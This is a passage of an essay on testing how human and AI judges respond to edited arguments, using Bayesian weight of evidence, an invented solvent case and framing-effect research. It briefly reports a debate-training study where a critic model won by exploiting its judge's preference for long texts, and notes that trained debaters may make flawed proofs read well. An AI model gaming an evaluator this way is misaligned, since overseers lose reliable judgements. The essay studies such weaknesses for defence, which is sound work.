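# When an edit to an argument should change a judge's verdict, and when it should not

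## Why a changed verdict is not by itself a mistake

An edit test is a way to study how a judge, either a person or an AI model, responds to arguments. A tester changes something in an argument's text, such as a word, the order of the points, or a whole premise, and has the judge give a verdict on both the original and the edited version. A verdict here means a discrete decision, such as yes or no, or which of two debaters is right. If the two verdicts differ, the tester asks why.

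Researchers run many of these tests on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because such models now score, rank and classify the output of other AI systems. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the RAND Corporation that makes the edits automatically. The software paraphrases a text, changes its layout or length, or rewrites it so that the right answer reverses. It then checks whether the model's judgement changes when, and only when, the right answer does. None of the four models tested was reliable on all four benchmarks.

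Edit tests are also relevant to a proposal for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested having two AI systems argue over a question before a human judge, who picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In later versions, the judge is often a weaker AI model.

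A debater under this kind of training learns whatever wins, which can include exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems. The model proposed a solution in one role and attacked it in another, and a smaller model, acting as judge, voted eight times on whether the solution was right. Each side's share of the votes became its reward. The judge stayed accurate for longer than it did in training without a critic, but only after the researchers capped the length of the critiques. In early runs without a cap, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Before training begins, a tester could check for this weakness by padding a critique with words that add no point to it and seeing whether the verdict changes.

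### Three explanations of a changed verdict

A changed verdict after an edit does not by itself show that the judge erred or that something irrelevant swayed it. The edit may have changed the evidence, giving a competent judge reason to reconsider. Or the judge might have changed its verdict on a second reading even without the edit.

A tester can easily change the evidence by accident. One of the edits that Dev and colleagues use adds explanation to a text while keeping its facts the same, and they expect the score to stay the same too. That seems fair when the grader already understands the answer. But a debate judge who missed the point of an argument may be right to give it more weight once someone has explained it. The tester has to hold fixed the force of the argument, meaning how far the argument, as presented, should move a rational judge, given what that judge knows.

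The same doubt applies to some published rates of changed verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), surface edits to accounts of moral conflicts reversed 7–8% of the AI verdicts, and shifts of perspective reversed 21–27%. The rates alone don't show whether the second figure is higher because point of view easily misleads the models or because a story told from another point of view gives them different information. Who tells a story, and how, can be evidence about what happened.

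Verdicts also often change by chance, even at settings that one would expect to prevent it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had AI judges compare the same pairs of answers ten times, with each model's version fixed and its temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, set to zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still flipped its verdicts at rates of 4.9% and 5.3% on two standard sets of prompts. Rates for other judges ranged from 0.13% to nearly 10%, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's.

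Human experts do not always repeat their own decisions either. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners pairs of prints that they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them that they had seen the pairs before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90.1% of their decisions that two prints did not match. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

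Given numbers like these, a 7% rate of change after surface edits might be an effect of the edits or mostly noise. To tell which, a tester needs the repeat baseline, which is how often the same judge changes its verdict when it rereads the same texts without any edits.

### The solvent case

We can quantify this with an invented case. Two debaters disagree about whether a solvent made workers at a factory ill. Debater A says it did and offers two premises: "Records suggest that exposed workers fell ill far more often" and "Exposure came before illness." Debater B objects, "The exposed workers were older."

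Each item has a likelihood ratio, which is the item's probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The records have a ratio of 4, meaning a judge would be four times as likely to see such records if the solvent had made the workers ill as if it had not. The timing has a ratio of 1.5, so it helps A a little, though illness might easily have followed exposure by coincidence. The workers' age has a ratio of 1/2 because it is twice as probable if the claim is false as if it is true.

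The judge starts with even odds, 1 to 1. The case also stipulates that the three items are independent given the claim. In other words, once the judge supposes the claim true, or supposes it false, learning one item would not make another more or less likely. The ratios then simply multiply:

1 × 4 × 1.5 × 1/2 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the claim correspond to a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

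| Item | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 | 0.50 |
| Records of illness | 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Exposure came first | 1.5 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Exposed workers were older | 1/2 | 3 | 0.75 |

The assumption of independence is a simplification that would probably not hold in a real factory. Older people fall ill more often whatever they breathe, so the workers' age would partly explain the records.

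### Verdict and credence

The 0.75 is the judge's credence, the probability the judge gives to the disputed claim. The judge reaches a verdict by comparing this credence with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the judge in the solvent case finds for A. With the same evidence and credence, a regulator who acts only at 0.8 or above would decline to find for A.

This matters for edit tests because whether a verdict changes does not show how far the edit moved the judge's credence. Suppose that one edit lowers a judge's credence from 0.75 to 0.55, and another lowers a judge's credence from 0.51 to 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, a count of changed verdicts includes only the second edit, even though the first moved the credence ten times as far.

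Being close to the threshold also helps to explain chance changes in a judge's verdict, because a small random shift in credence is then enough to cross it. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the variation among their examiners to borderline cases in which the examiners had to choose a category. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was only slight, they did so in 17 of 29, not much more than the half expected by chance.

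Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a similar gap between verdicts and graded scores in two small OpenAI models. He asked each model 50 times which of two answers was better and, separately, had it score each answer from 1 to 10. On average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their question, while the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. The models kept naming winners where their own scores showed hardly any difference. (Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so part of the 13.6% may be an effect of order.)

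The obvious remedy is to ask judges for more detail than a verdict gives. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities so that they could express low confidence when a debate had not helped them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges, including 507 people, chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after a debate. Such a rating is useful, but it differs from a credence, because a judge who finds the two statements equally likely has a credence of 0.5 in each and might well report a confidence of 0.

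A share of votes is also not a credence. In the training set-up of Kenton and colleagues, a perfectly steady judge would vote the same way all eight times whether its credence was 0.6 or 0.99.

### Invariance tests, directional tests and contrast sets

The idea of testing a system by editing its input is older than AI judges. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software, and named two kinds of test that people still use.

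In an invariance test, the tester makes an edit that should not change the output. For example, suppose a program rates whether a text is positive or negative. If a customer writes to an airline about a flight to Cuba, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" should not alter the rating. One commercial program's rating changed in 20.8% of such cases.

In a directional expectation test, the output should change in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of a message should not make the rating more positive, but the same program failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases like this one. Invariance tests alone are not enough, because a judge that always answered yes would pass all of them.

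Ribeiro and colleagues took both ideas from software engineering, where testers had long checked how a program's outputs relate to one another. This approach is useful because the tester needs to know only how the answers to two versions of an item should relate, not the right answer to either. How they should relate depends on the task, though. In some tasks, swapping one place name for another should not change the answer. But when the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, changing "England" to "Turkey" in only one of them should change it.

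*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the experts who build a test set should also make small edits to its items, typically ones that change the right answer. It calls the resulting groups of near-identical items contrast sets. In one example, the statement that school uniforms emphasise social divisions counts against the claim that uniforms should be worn at school. If "worn" is changed to "banned", the same statement counts in favour of the claim.

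Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models they tested did worse on the edited items in every dataset, by up to about 25 points. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers took the tests themselves on four of the datasets, each answering items that someone else had edited. On film reviews their accuracy hardly changed (94.3% against 93.9%), while the model's fell by 9.6 points. On a dataset about what pronouns refer to, the humans lost 6.8 points and the model 15.1, so some of the model's loss there may well reflect harder items. The researchers also concede that contrast sets can reveal faults but not rule them out, since a model that gets every edited item right may still fail on an edit that nobody thought of.

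Both methods require the tester to know whether and how an edit should change the right answer. This is usually easy for film reviews and place names. For an argument, the tester has to work out how far the edit should move the judge's credence (the due shift) and whether that is enough to move it across the threshold.

### Four edits to the solvent case

Most edits to arguments fall into four kinds. Here is one of each, all of them to debater A's side of the solvent case.

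| Kind of edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Records suggest that exposed workers fell ill far more often." | "Records suggest that illness was far more common among exposed workers." |
| Reordering | A gives the records, then the timing. | A gives the timing, then the records. |
| Changing a hedge | "Records suggest that exposed workers fell ill far more often." | "Records show that exposed workers fell ill far more often." |
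| Removing a premise | A gives the records and the timing. | A gives only the records. |

A hedge is a word or phrase that makes a claim less firm, as "suggest" does here. The edit to the hedge replaces one word, while the rewording changes most of a sentence and the reordering moves everything A offers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply CheckList's pair of tests to AI judges. They point out that the amount of altered text does not show how much an edit should matter, since a two-word change to a quantifier such as "some" or "all" can alter the correct verdict, and a rewritten paragraph can leave it the same.

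## Working out how far an edit should move the judge

To predict what an edit should do, a tester needs a measure of how strongly an argument supports its claim. The judge's final credence is a poor measure of this, because it also reflects what the judge believed beforehand. A judge who was nearly sure before a debate may still be nearly sure after it without having learned anything. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, therefore distinguish a person's final conviction from the change in conviction that an argument produces, which they call the argument's force. Their example "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid, since its conclusion cannot be false if its premise is true. But it has no force, because the premise gives nobody a reason to believe the conclusion more than before.

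Hahn and Oaksford's account is Bayesian. It treats degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them by likelihood ratios, as the judge in the solvent case does. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), they applied it to three kinds of argument that textbooks class as fallacies: arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes. They hold that an argument of any of these kinds can be strong or weak, depending on its content.

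An argument from ignorance treats a lack of evidence against a claim as a reason to believe it. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a poor one, but "This drug is safe, because trials have found no side effects" has the same form and may be a good one. The likelihood ratio accounts for the difference. Hahn (2020) explains in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* that the remark about the drug is worthless if nobody has run a trial, because it would then be as true of a dangerous drug as of a safe one. Suppose that a trial finds side effects in a dangerous drug half the time and never finds them in a safe one. One clean trial then has a ratio of 2, and five independent clean trials have a ratio of 32. Changing "one trial" to "five trials" is a tiny edit, but it multiplies the ratio by 16.

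### Weight of evidence

Taking logarithms turns products of likelihood ratios into sums, which are easier to compare. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1985) defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds. His basic rule is that the initial log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) plus the weight of evidence equal the final log-odds.

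The usual unit dates from the Second World War. Alan Turing and his fellow codebreakers recorded weights of evidence on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so he named the unit the ban, and a tenth of it the deciban:

weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4. Good took a deciban to be roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. Doubling the odds takes 3 decibans, and multiplying them by ten takes 10.

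In the solvent case, the judge starts at even odds, or 0 decibans. The records of illness add 6.0, the timing adds 1.8 and the workers' age subtracts 3.0. That leaves the judge at 4.8 decibans, which is odds of 3 to 1, or a credence of 0.75.

Good shows that subtracting one credence from another, though simpler, is a poor way to measure support. A rise of 0.25 from 0.5 needs evidence with a ratio of 3. The same rise from 0.75 needs proof, and from 0.9 it is impossible because the probability would exceed 1. The same evidence also moves a credence by different amounts depending on where the credence starts. Records with a ratio of 4 take a judge from 0.5 to 0.8, but from 0.95 only to 0.987.

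### The formula for the due shift

The due shift of an edit is the difference between the log-odds that the edited message warrants and the log-odds that the original warrants:

due shift = log O(claim | edited message, K) − log O(claim | original message, K)

Here O stands for the odds of the claim, the upright bar means "given", and K is everything else the judge knows, including who is speaking and why. Both terms on the right contain the same initial log-odds, which cancel and leave

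due shift = weight of edited message − weight of original message

So a tester can work out the due shift without knowing the judge's initial probability for the claim. If debater A drops the point about timing, the due shift is −1.8 decibans, and the probability given by a judge who began at even odds should fall from 0.75 to 0.67. If A drops the records instead, the due shift is −6.0 decibans, and that probability should fall to 0.43. If A gives the same two premises in the opposite order, the due shift is zero, because the items are independent by stipulation and their decibans add up to the same total in either order.

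K can change these answers completely. A judge who has already read the factory's records learns nothing when A cites them, so for that judge deleting the citation has a due shift of zero. An AI judge may know a great deal about a well-known dispute from its training, and a tester who ignores this will expect shifts that are not due. (Courts add a complication by telling jurors to disregard some things they know, such as previous convictions.)

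### Why the speaker matters

So far the judge has taken A's premises as accurate. If the judge has only A's word for them, the evidence is A's report of the records rather than the records themselves, and A wants to win. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to include the speaker's reliability in the likelihood ratio. The judge works out how probable the report would be from a reliable speaker and from an unreliable one, then averages the two, weighted by the probability that the speaker is reliable.

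Suppose that a reliable debater would report such records with probability 0.8 if the solvent caused the illness and 0.2 if it did not, which gives the familiar ratio of 4. An unreliable debater would report them with probability 0.9 either way. If the judge thinks there is a 0.6 chance that A is reliable, the probabilities of hearing the report are:

- if the claim is true, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.84
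- if the claim is false, 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48

The ratio is now 0.84/0.48, or 1.75, so the report provides 2.4 decibans of evidence, compared with 6.0 for the records themselves. Doubts about the speaker also limit how far better evidence can move the judge. Even if a reliable debater would never report such records when the claim was false, the ratio would rise only to 0.84/0.36, about 2.3. An edit that made the records conclusive should settle the matter for a judge who fully trusts A, but it should move this judge by little more than one deciban.

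Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which one speaker defends a claim and another asks for the source. In one dialogue, the first speaker says a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects, and says they read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be, from 0 to 10. Stronger evidence and a better source each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. The ratings cannot show that the students were right, which depends on the probability calculation, but they suggest that ordinary readers take the speaker into account. A tester who hides or changes the speaker's identity may therefore change how far every other edit in the test should move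 the judge.

### Four standards for a neutral edit

Testers seldom calculate a due shift. They usually call an edit neutral on one of four simpler grounds:

- the two texts are logically equivalent, so that neither could be true while the other was false
- the two texts are information equivalent, so that the choice of one over the other tells the judge nothing relevant
- the correct answer to the question is the same after the edit
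- a panel of competent readers sees no difference in how strong the two versions are

These grounds often lead to different answers. Suppose the solvent did make the workers ill, and a tester makes one of four edits to A's side. In the second and third edits, the new sentence replaces "Records suggest that exposed workers fell ill far more often."

| Edit | Logically equivalent? | Information equivalent? | Correct answer unchanged? | Panel sees no difference? | Due shift |
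|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the records | No | No | Yes | No | −6.0 decibans |
| "Records suggest that unexposed workers fell ill far less often." | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | Probably | Zero or slightly down |
| "Records suggest that most workers who fell ill had been exposed." | No | No | Yes | Possibly | Down |
| Add "The factory has two gates." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Zero |

The correct answer is "yes" in every row of the table, and would be for any other edit too. Whether the solvent made the workers ill is a fact about the factory, so a tester can't change it by editing A's text.

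The records are A's only good evidence for a claim that happens to be true. If they are deleted, the judge is left with weak evidence from the timing and a somewhat stronger objection about age, and a credence of 0.43 is the right response. A judge who now finds against A is wrong about the solvent but has read the argument correctly. A tester who uses the correct answer as the standard would record that verdict as a failure of invariance, and would give full marks to a judge who kept saying yes with hardly any evidence. Hahn makes the general point that we have to assess an argument's quality without first settling whether its claim is true.

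The same standard works well when the question is about the text itself. Chen and colleagues sort their edits by whether the correct verdict changes, and their judges decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Deleting "may" from such a claim can change the correct verdict, because the claim's wording is part of what is being judged. They add that the classification depends on the criterion. Making a text more formal should not change a verdict on how well a claim fits its evidence, but it may change a verdict on tone.

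Logical equivalence fails in two ways. It is too strict about the factory gates, because the longer text makes an extra claim, though nobody should care about it. It is also too lenient, because speakers do not choose their words at random, as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) explain in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. A doctor who tells a patient that 85% of people survive a treatment, rather than that 15% die, may be hinting that the treatment does better than the alternatives. Similarly, a debater who makes the unexposed workers the subject of the sentence may be hinting that they were the unusual group, perhaps young office staff who were rarely ill to begin with. That wording would then be a reason to trust the comparison less, even though the two sentences about illness rates are true in exactly the same circumstances.

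McKenzie and colleagues say that a hint of this kind does not justify every response to it. The background facts must affect which wording speakers choose and must also bear on the judgement. The choice between "six" and "half a dozen" might reveal something about the speaker, but it is hard to see how it could reveal anything about a solvent.

When the tester in an edit test picks the wording at random, the wording carries no hint. But a judge who believes the debater picked it is still entitled to look for one, because how far the edit should move the judge depends on what the judge knows, not on what the tester knows. Telling the judge that the tester picked the wording at random would remove the problem but make the debate less natural. The experiments on this kind of hint belong with rewording.

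A panel of readers can catch hints that a logician would miss, but it can also share the judge's mistakes. "Most workers who fell ill had been exposed" sounds much like the original premise. But if nine in ten workers at the factory handled the solvent, most of those who fell ill would have been exposed even if the solvent were harmless. The likelihood ratio falls towards 1, and a hurried panel might not notice. Hahn raises the same difficulty about research on persuasion, where psychologists often classify an argument as strong because a group of people said beforehand that it was, even though the group could be wrong.

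The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed letting decision makers compare both versions and say whether the differences justify different choices. Decision makers do not always want the consistency that researchers expect. McKenzie and colleagues cite two experiments with a well-known problem about a disease, in which some people chose differently depending on whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost. Afterwards, 69% of these people in one experiment and only 47% in the other said that the two descriptions should be treated the same.

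Of the four standards, information equivalence comes closest to a due shift of zero, because it concerns what the judge learns from the text. Nobody can establish it from the text alone. Logic and reader panels can help a tester check for it, as long as the tester doesn't treat either one as information equivalence itself.

### When the due shift should reverse the verdict

The judge's initial credence cancels out of the due shift but still affects the verdict, so a tester has to know how far the judge is from the threshold to predict a reversal. A threshold of 0.5 is 0 decibans, and the judge in the solvent case is at 4.8. Losing the timing lowers the judge to 3.0, which is still a verdict for A. Losing the records lowers the judge to −1.2, so the verdict should change.

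Suppose a more sceptical judge gives the claim initial odds of 0.4 to 1. After hearing everything, this judge is at 0.55 and finds for A. Without the timing, the judge should fall to 0.44 and find for B. The due shift is −1.8 decibans for both judges, and both respond to it perfectly, but only the sceptic changes sides. Whether the verdict changes also depends on the threshold. If B withdraws the objection about age, the judge who began at even odds should rise from 4.8 to 7.8 decibans. This doesn't change a verdict with a threshold of 0.5, but a regulator who acts at 0.8 (6.0 decibans) would switch from refusing to acting.

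Counting changed verdicts can therefore lead us to fault the wrong judge. A judge who moves from 0.51 to 0.49 because an edit slightly weakened the argument has changed verdict but responded correctly. One who falls from 0.95 to 0.65 after a mere rewording has responded incorrectly, even though the verdict is the same. The first moved by about a third of a deciban and the second by 10, which would be the right response to evidence ten times as probable if the claim were false as if it were true.

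A tester can avoid some of this by choosing cases where the due shift either crosses the threshold by a wide margin or stays well clear of it. Chen and colleagues instead ask each AI judge for a graded score and apply the cut-off themselves, which at least applies the same rule to all the judges. But to compare an actual shift with a due shift, a tester needs credences and should convert them to log-odds before subtracting.

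### When rational judges disagree about strength

The ratios in the solvent case are stipulated, but real arguments don't come with numbers. One competent epidemiologist might reasonably give the records a ratio of 2 and another a ratio of 8. That disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that nobody can say when a judge has moved too far.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Hahn and Oaksford point out that people who start with different credences can still agree about how strong an argument is. If they don't, they must disagree about something besides the starting point. An opponent and a supporter of the claim might end up with credences of 0.2 and 0.9 and still agree that the records weigh 6 decibans. The initial credence drops out of the formula for the due shift, so differences in where people start don't affect the result.

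When people disagree about the evidence itself, a tester can use a range. If the records have a ratio somewhere between 2 and 8, the due shift for deleting them is between −3.0 and −9.0 decibans. A judge who moves down by 5 has made no demonstrable error, but one who moves down by 20, or moves up, has. The range may even be enough to settle whether the verdict should change. A judge who starts at even odds should have a credence between 0.60 and 0.86 with the records and 0.43 without them, so at a threshold of 0.5, deleting them should change the verdict whichever epidemiologist is right.

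This is all consistent with Bayesian practice. Good regarded probabilities with upper and lower limits as more fundamental than exact ones, but used exact ones in his survey for simplicity. Hahn and Oaksford also suggest using intervals, or a scale with only a few points, together with a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with different inputs to see whether the answer changes.

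A tester who cannot justify even a range can still predict the direction of the shift. When every reasonable ratio for a premise is above 1, deleting the premise should not raise the judge's credence. Hahn, Harris and Oaksford (2013), in *Rational argument, rational inference*, defend predictions of this sort as more than second best. They describe an experiment with 73 people that tested whether an argument from positive evidence seems stronger than a matching argument from ignorance, and whether a reliable source makes an argument more convincing. Both predictions held, and neither required anyone to agree on a number. However, a directional test cannot detect overreaction. A judge who drops from 0.75 to 0.05 because A left out the point about timing still passes, because the credence moved in the right direction.

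Good advises people to split their evidence into pieces and see whether their judgements fit together, a check that needs no outside estimate of the evidence's strength. A tester could ask a judge for the odds given the records alone, then for the factor by which the timing should multiply those odds, and then for the odds given both. If the last figure differs widely from the product of the first two, the judge is inconsistent.

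When the evidence supports a range of credences that includes the judge's threshold, a reversed verdict gives testers only weak evidence of a fault, even if the edit was neutral. Suppose the evidence supports any credence from 0.45 to 0.60 and the threshold is 0.5. The evidence doesn't settle which verdict the judge should give, so the judge has to pick one, and might pick differently after an edit with a due shift of zero. McKenzie and colleagues make a similar argument about choices. They say that someone who values a hat at between 10 and 20 dollars, and no more precisely than that, makes no error by accepting a price of 15 under one description and refusing it under another.

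### Judges who cannot see every consequence

Probability theory describes a logically omniscient judge, who sees everything that follows from what they believe. Hahn and Oaksford accept this as part of the ideal of rationality, which commits people to the consequences of their beliefs, even those they have never thought of. A logically omniscient judge is already certain of any theorem that follows from the axioms, so neither a clear proof nor a muddled one should make any difference.

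Real judges fall short of this ideal. Suppose a debater gives a proof in five dense lines that the judge cannot follow, and an edit spells out the same proof in forty easy steps. The judge reads the steps, finds no gap and is persuaded. This is sensible by any ordinary standard, but it fails an invariance test under the ideal standard because the due shift was zero.

The Bayesian account can describe what happened if the tester treats the judge's checking as evidence. Suppose this judge finds no gap in 90% of correct proofs written out in this way, and in 20% of flawed ones. Finding no gap then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, or 6.5 decibans. If the judge learned nothing from the dense version, the due shift from the dense version to the clearer one is 6.5 decibans for this judge and zero for an omniscient one.

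That figure depends on how well the judge catches mistakes. If 60% of flawed proofs also get past the judge when written out smoothly, the ratio is only 1.5 and the due shift is 1.8 decibans. If 90% do, the due shift is zero, and any confidence the judge gains from the clearer version is unwarranted. A tester can estimate these rates by giving the judge a mixture of sound and flawed proofs in the clearer style. The mixture should resemble what the debaters produce, since a debater who has learned to win may be unusually good at making a flawed proof read well.

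The tester therefore has to decide before the test whether the standard is an ideal judge or a bounded one. For a bounded judge, the tester also has to specify how long the judge has to read, what background the judge brings, and whether the judge can look things up or run calculations. Otherwise, the tester could wait for the results and then call any shift after a clarifying edit either legitimate learning or a failure. The ideal standard measures how far a judge falls short of perfect reasoning, and Hahn defends it as a norm that people may or may not live up to. The bounded standard is usually more apt for AI safety via debate, because that proposal depends on arguments helping a judge see what the judge could not have worked out alone.

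## Rewording the argument

Rewording seems the least likely of the four kinds of edit to justify a different verdict. If two sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, it is hard to see why a judge should respond to them differently. Under the principle that decision researchers call description invariance, equivalent descriptions should lead to the same judgement or choice. They call each wording a frame, and a violation of the principle a framing effect.

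The best-known framing effect comes from a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Grüne-Yanoff (2016) describes in *Framing*. People chose between two programmes for fighting an imagined outbreak of disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 instead read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

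| Wording | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost | 22% | 78% |

Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the average could reasonably pick either. That doesn't explain why the majority's choice changed with the wording. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no single theory could both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should, because people reliably respond to frames and, in their view, nothing could justify doing so.

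If they were right, a tester could treat every logically equivalent rewording as a force-preserving edit and count every changed verdict as a fault. Later researchers have defended some framing effects on several grounds, but not all of these defences help a judge deciding a question of fact.

### Wording as a clue

One simple argument for description invariance is that whatever follows from a statement also follows from any logically equivalent statement, so the two should have the same effect on a decision. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, accept the premise but point out that a listener also learns which statement the speaker made. That a speaker called the cup half empty is a different fact from the speaker calling it half full, and different things may follow from it.

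McKenzie and Nelson (2003) found that people called a cup filled to its midpoint "half empty" more often if it had started full than if it had started empty. Other people, who heard only the description, were more likely to infer that the cup had started full if it was called "half empty" rather than "half full". The starting level is a reference point, a level against which the speaker compares the thing described. Similarly, people were more likely to infer that an old medical treatment had a lower survival rate when they read that the new one had a 50% survival rate than when they read that it had a 50% mortality rate.

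Listeners also seemed to notice how unusual a wording was. People usually describe containers by how full they are, so "half empty" is a stronger clue than "half full", and listeners inferred more from it.

In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) asked people to pour water from a full cup into an empty one and then put "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the table's edge. Both cups then held the same amount, but people asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full. Sher and McKenzie also found that wording can reveal an attitude. People describing a research team's record to a manager were more likely to give the number of its successes if they had read that the team was excellent than if they had read that it was poor. A manager who gives a larger budget to a team with "30 successes out of 50" than to one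 with "20 failures out of 50" may be responding sensibly to an implied recommendation.

This is why Sher and McKenzie replace logical equivalence with information equivalence. Their proof requires only Bayes' rule. Suppose a speaker is more likely to choose the first of two wordings when some background fact holds than when it doesn't. Hearing the first wording must then raise the probability of that fact, and hearing the second must lower it. If the fact bears on the listener's decision, a rational listener may respond differently to the two wordings.

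### What a wording can be worth

The solvent case shows how large the difference might be. The edit replaces "Records suggest that exposed workers fell ill far more often" with "Records suggest that unexposed workers fell ill far less often", and here we assume as the background fact that the unexposed workers were unusually healthy.

Suppose that, if the solvent is harmful, such records would turn up with probability 0.8 whoever the unexposed workers were. If it is harmless, they would turn up with probability 0.8 when the unexposed group is unusually healthy and 0.1 when it is ordinary. After reading the original wording, the judge thinks there is a 1 in 7 chance that the group is unusually healthy. If the claim is false, the probability of the records is

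1/7 × 0.8 + 6/7 × 0.1 = 0.2

and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, which is the ratio of 4 that the case has used all along.

Now suppose that debaters make the unexposed workers the subject of the sentence 40% of the time when that group is unusually healthy and 25% of the time when it is ordinary. They therefore use the original wording 60% and 75% of the time. Swapping one wording for the other multiplies the odds that the group is unusually healthy by

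(0.40/0.25) ÷ (0.60/0.75) = 2

The odds rise from 1:6 to 1:3, or a chance of 1 in 4. The records now have a probability of 0.275 if the claim is false, so their likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2.9. The judge's verdict should therefore shift by −1.4 decibans. A judge who would have given the claim a credence of 0.75 should now give it 0.69. A more sceptical judge should go from 0.55 to 0.47, which reverses the verdict.

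These numbers are invented, but a tester could estimate the ones about wording using Sher and McKenzie's method. The tester would give some debaters a case with an ordinary comparison group and others a case with an unusual one, ask them to present the records, and count how many debaters with each case write each sentence. If debaters write much the same sentences in both cases, a judge can learn little from this particular hint.

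### Whether the hints produce the effect

People might draw these inferences and still respond to frames for another reason. For example, a word like "survive" may have pleasant associations that make the treatment seem better. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) therefore tried to separate the inference from the wording.

They asked 414 students to imagine recruiting a basketball player whose record was "quite unusual". A control group read either that he had made 40% of his shots or that he had missed 60%, then rated his value to the team. A second group read the same descriptions but estimated how a typical player performs. Each student in a third group read one of those estimates as background information, then rated the player. Everyone in the third group read the same description of him, which said that he had made 40% of his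 shots and missed 60%.

| Group | Response | "Made" wording | "Missed" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one wording | Rating of the player, 0 to 10 | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Read one wording | Estimate of shots a typical player makes | 42.1% | 49.0% |
| Read both wordings and someone else's estimate | Rating of the player, 0 to 10 | 5.50 | 4.46 |

For the third group, the columns refer to the wording that the *other* student had read. Those estimates alone created a gap in the ratings, about two-thirds as large as the control group's (1.04 points against 1.51), though the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. So the experiment shows that inferences can produce a framing effect, but something else may also contribute to the ordinary one. The difference between the two average estimates lost statistical significance when the researchers put back eight students who had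 just repeated the player's own figure as the typical one.

Their second experiment looked at people who had less need of the hint. Among 364 people recruited online, those who got no answers right in a six-question basketball quiz rated a player about 2.3 points higher if he had "made 60%" of his free throws than if he had "missed 40%". For those who got every answer right, the predicted gap was only 0.56. Someone who follows professional basketball knows that 60% is very poor, whichever way a speaker puts it. The same experts still responded to the wording of a medical treatment as strongly as everyone else did, so they were not just immune to frames in general. (In an unplanned analysis, men showed no framing effect for the player whatever their score, and the pattern held only among women.)

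Similarly, a tester should expect the effect of a rewording to depend on how much the judge already knows about the dispute. A judge who already knows who the unexposed workers were can't learn it from the grammar of A's sentence, so the rewording should have no effect on that judge.

Most of this research asks people how good something is, but Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at beliefs about a matter of fact. Saying that girls are just as good as boys at maths makes boys the standard for comparison. Some people who read this sentence became more inclined to think that boys have more natural skill, compared with people who read it with the groups reversed. In two experiments with 1,593 people, those better at picking up such implications were more likely to show the effect.

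So the readers who changed their views were, in one sense, the better readers, but they may still have changed them too much. The sentence is some evidence that its writer takes boys as the standard, though it is very weak evidence about anyone's talent for mathematics.

### Did "200" mean "at least 200"?

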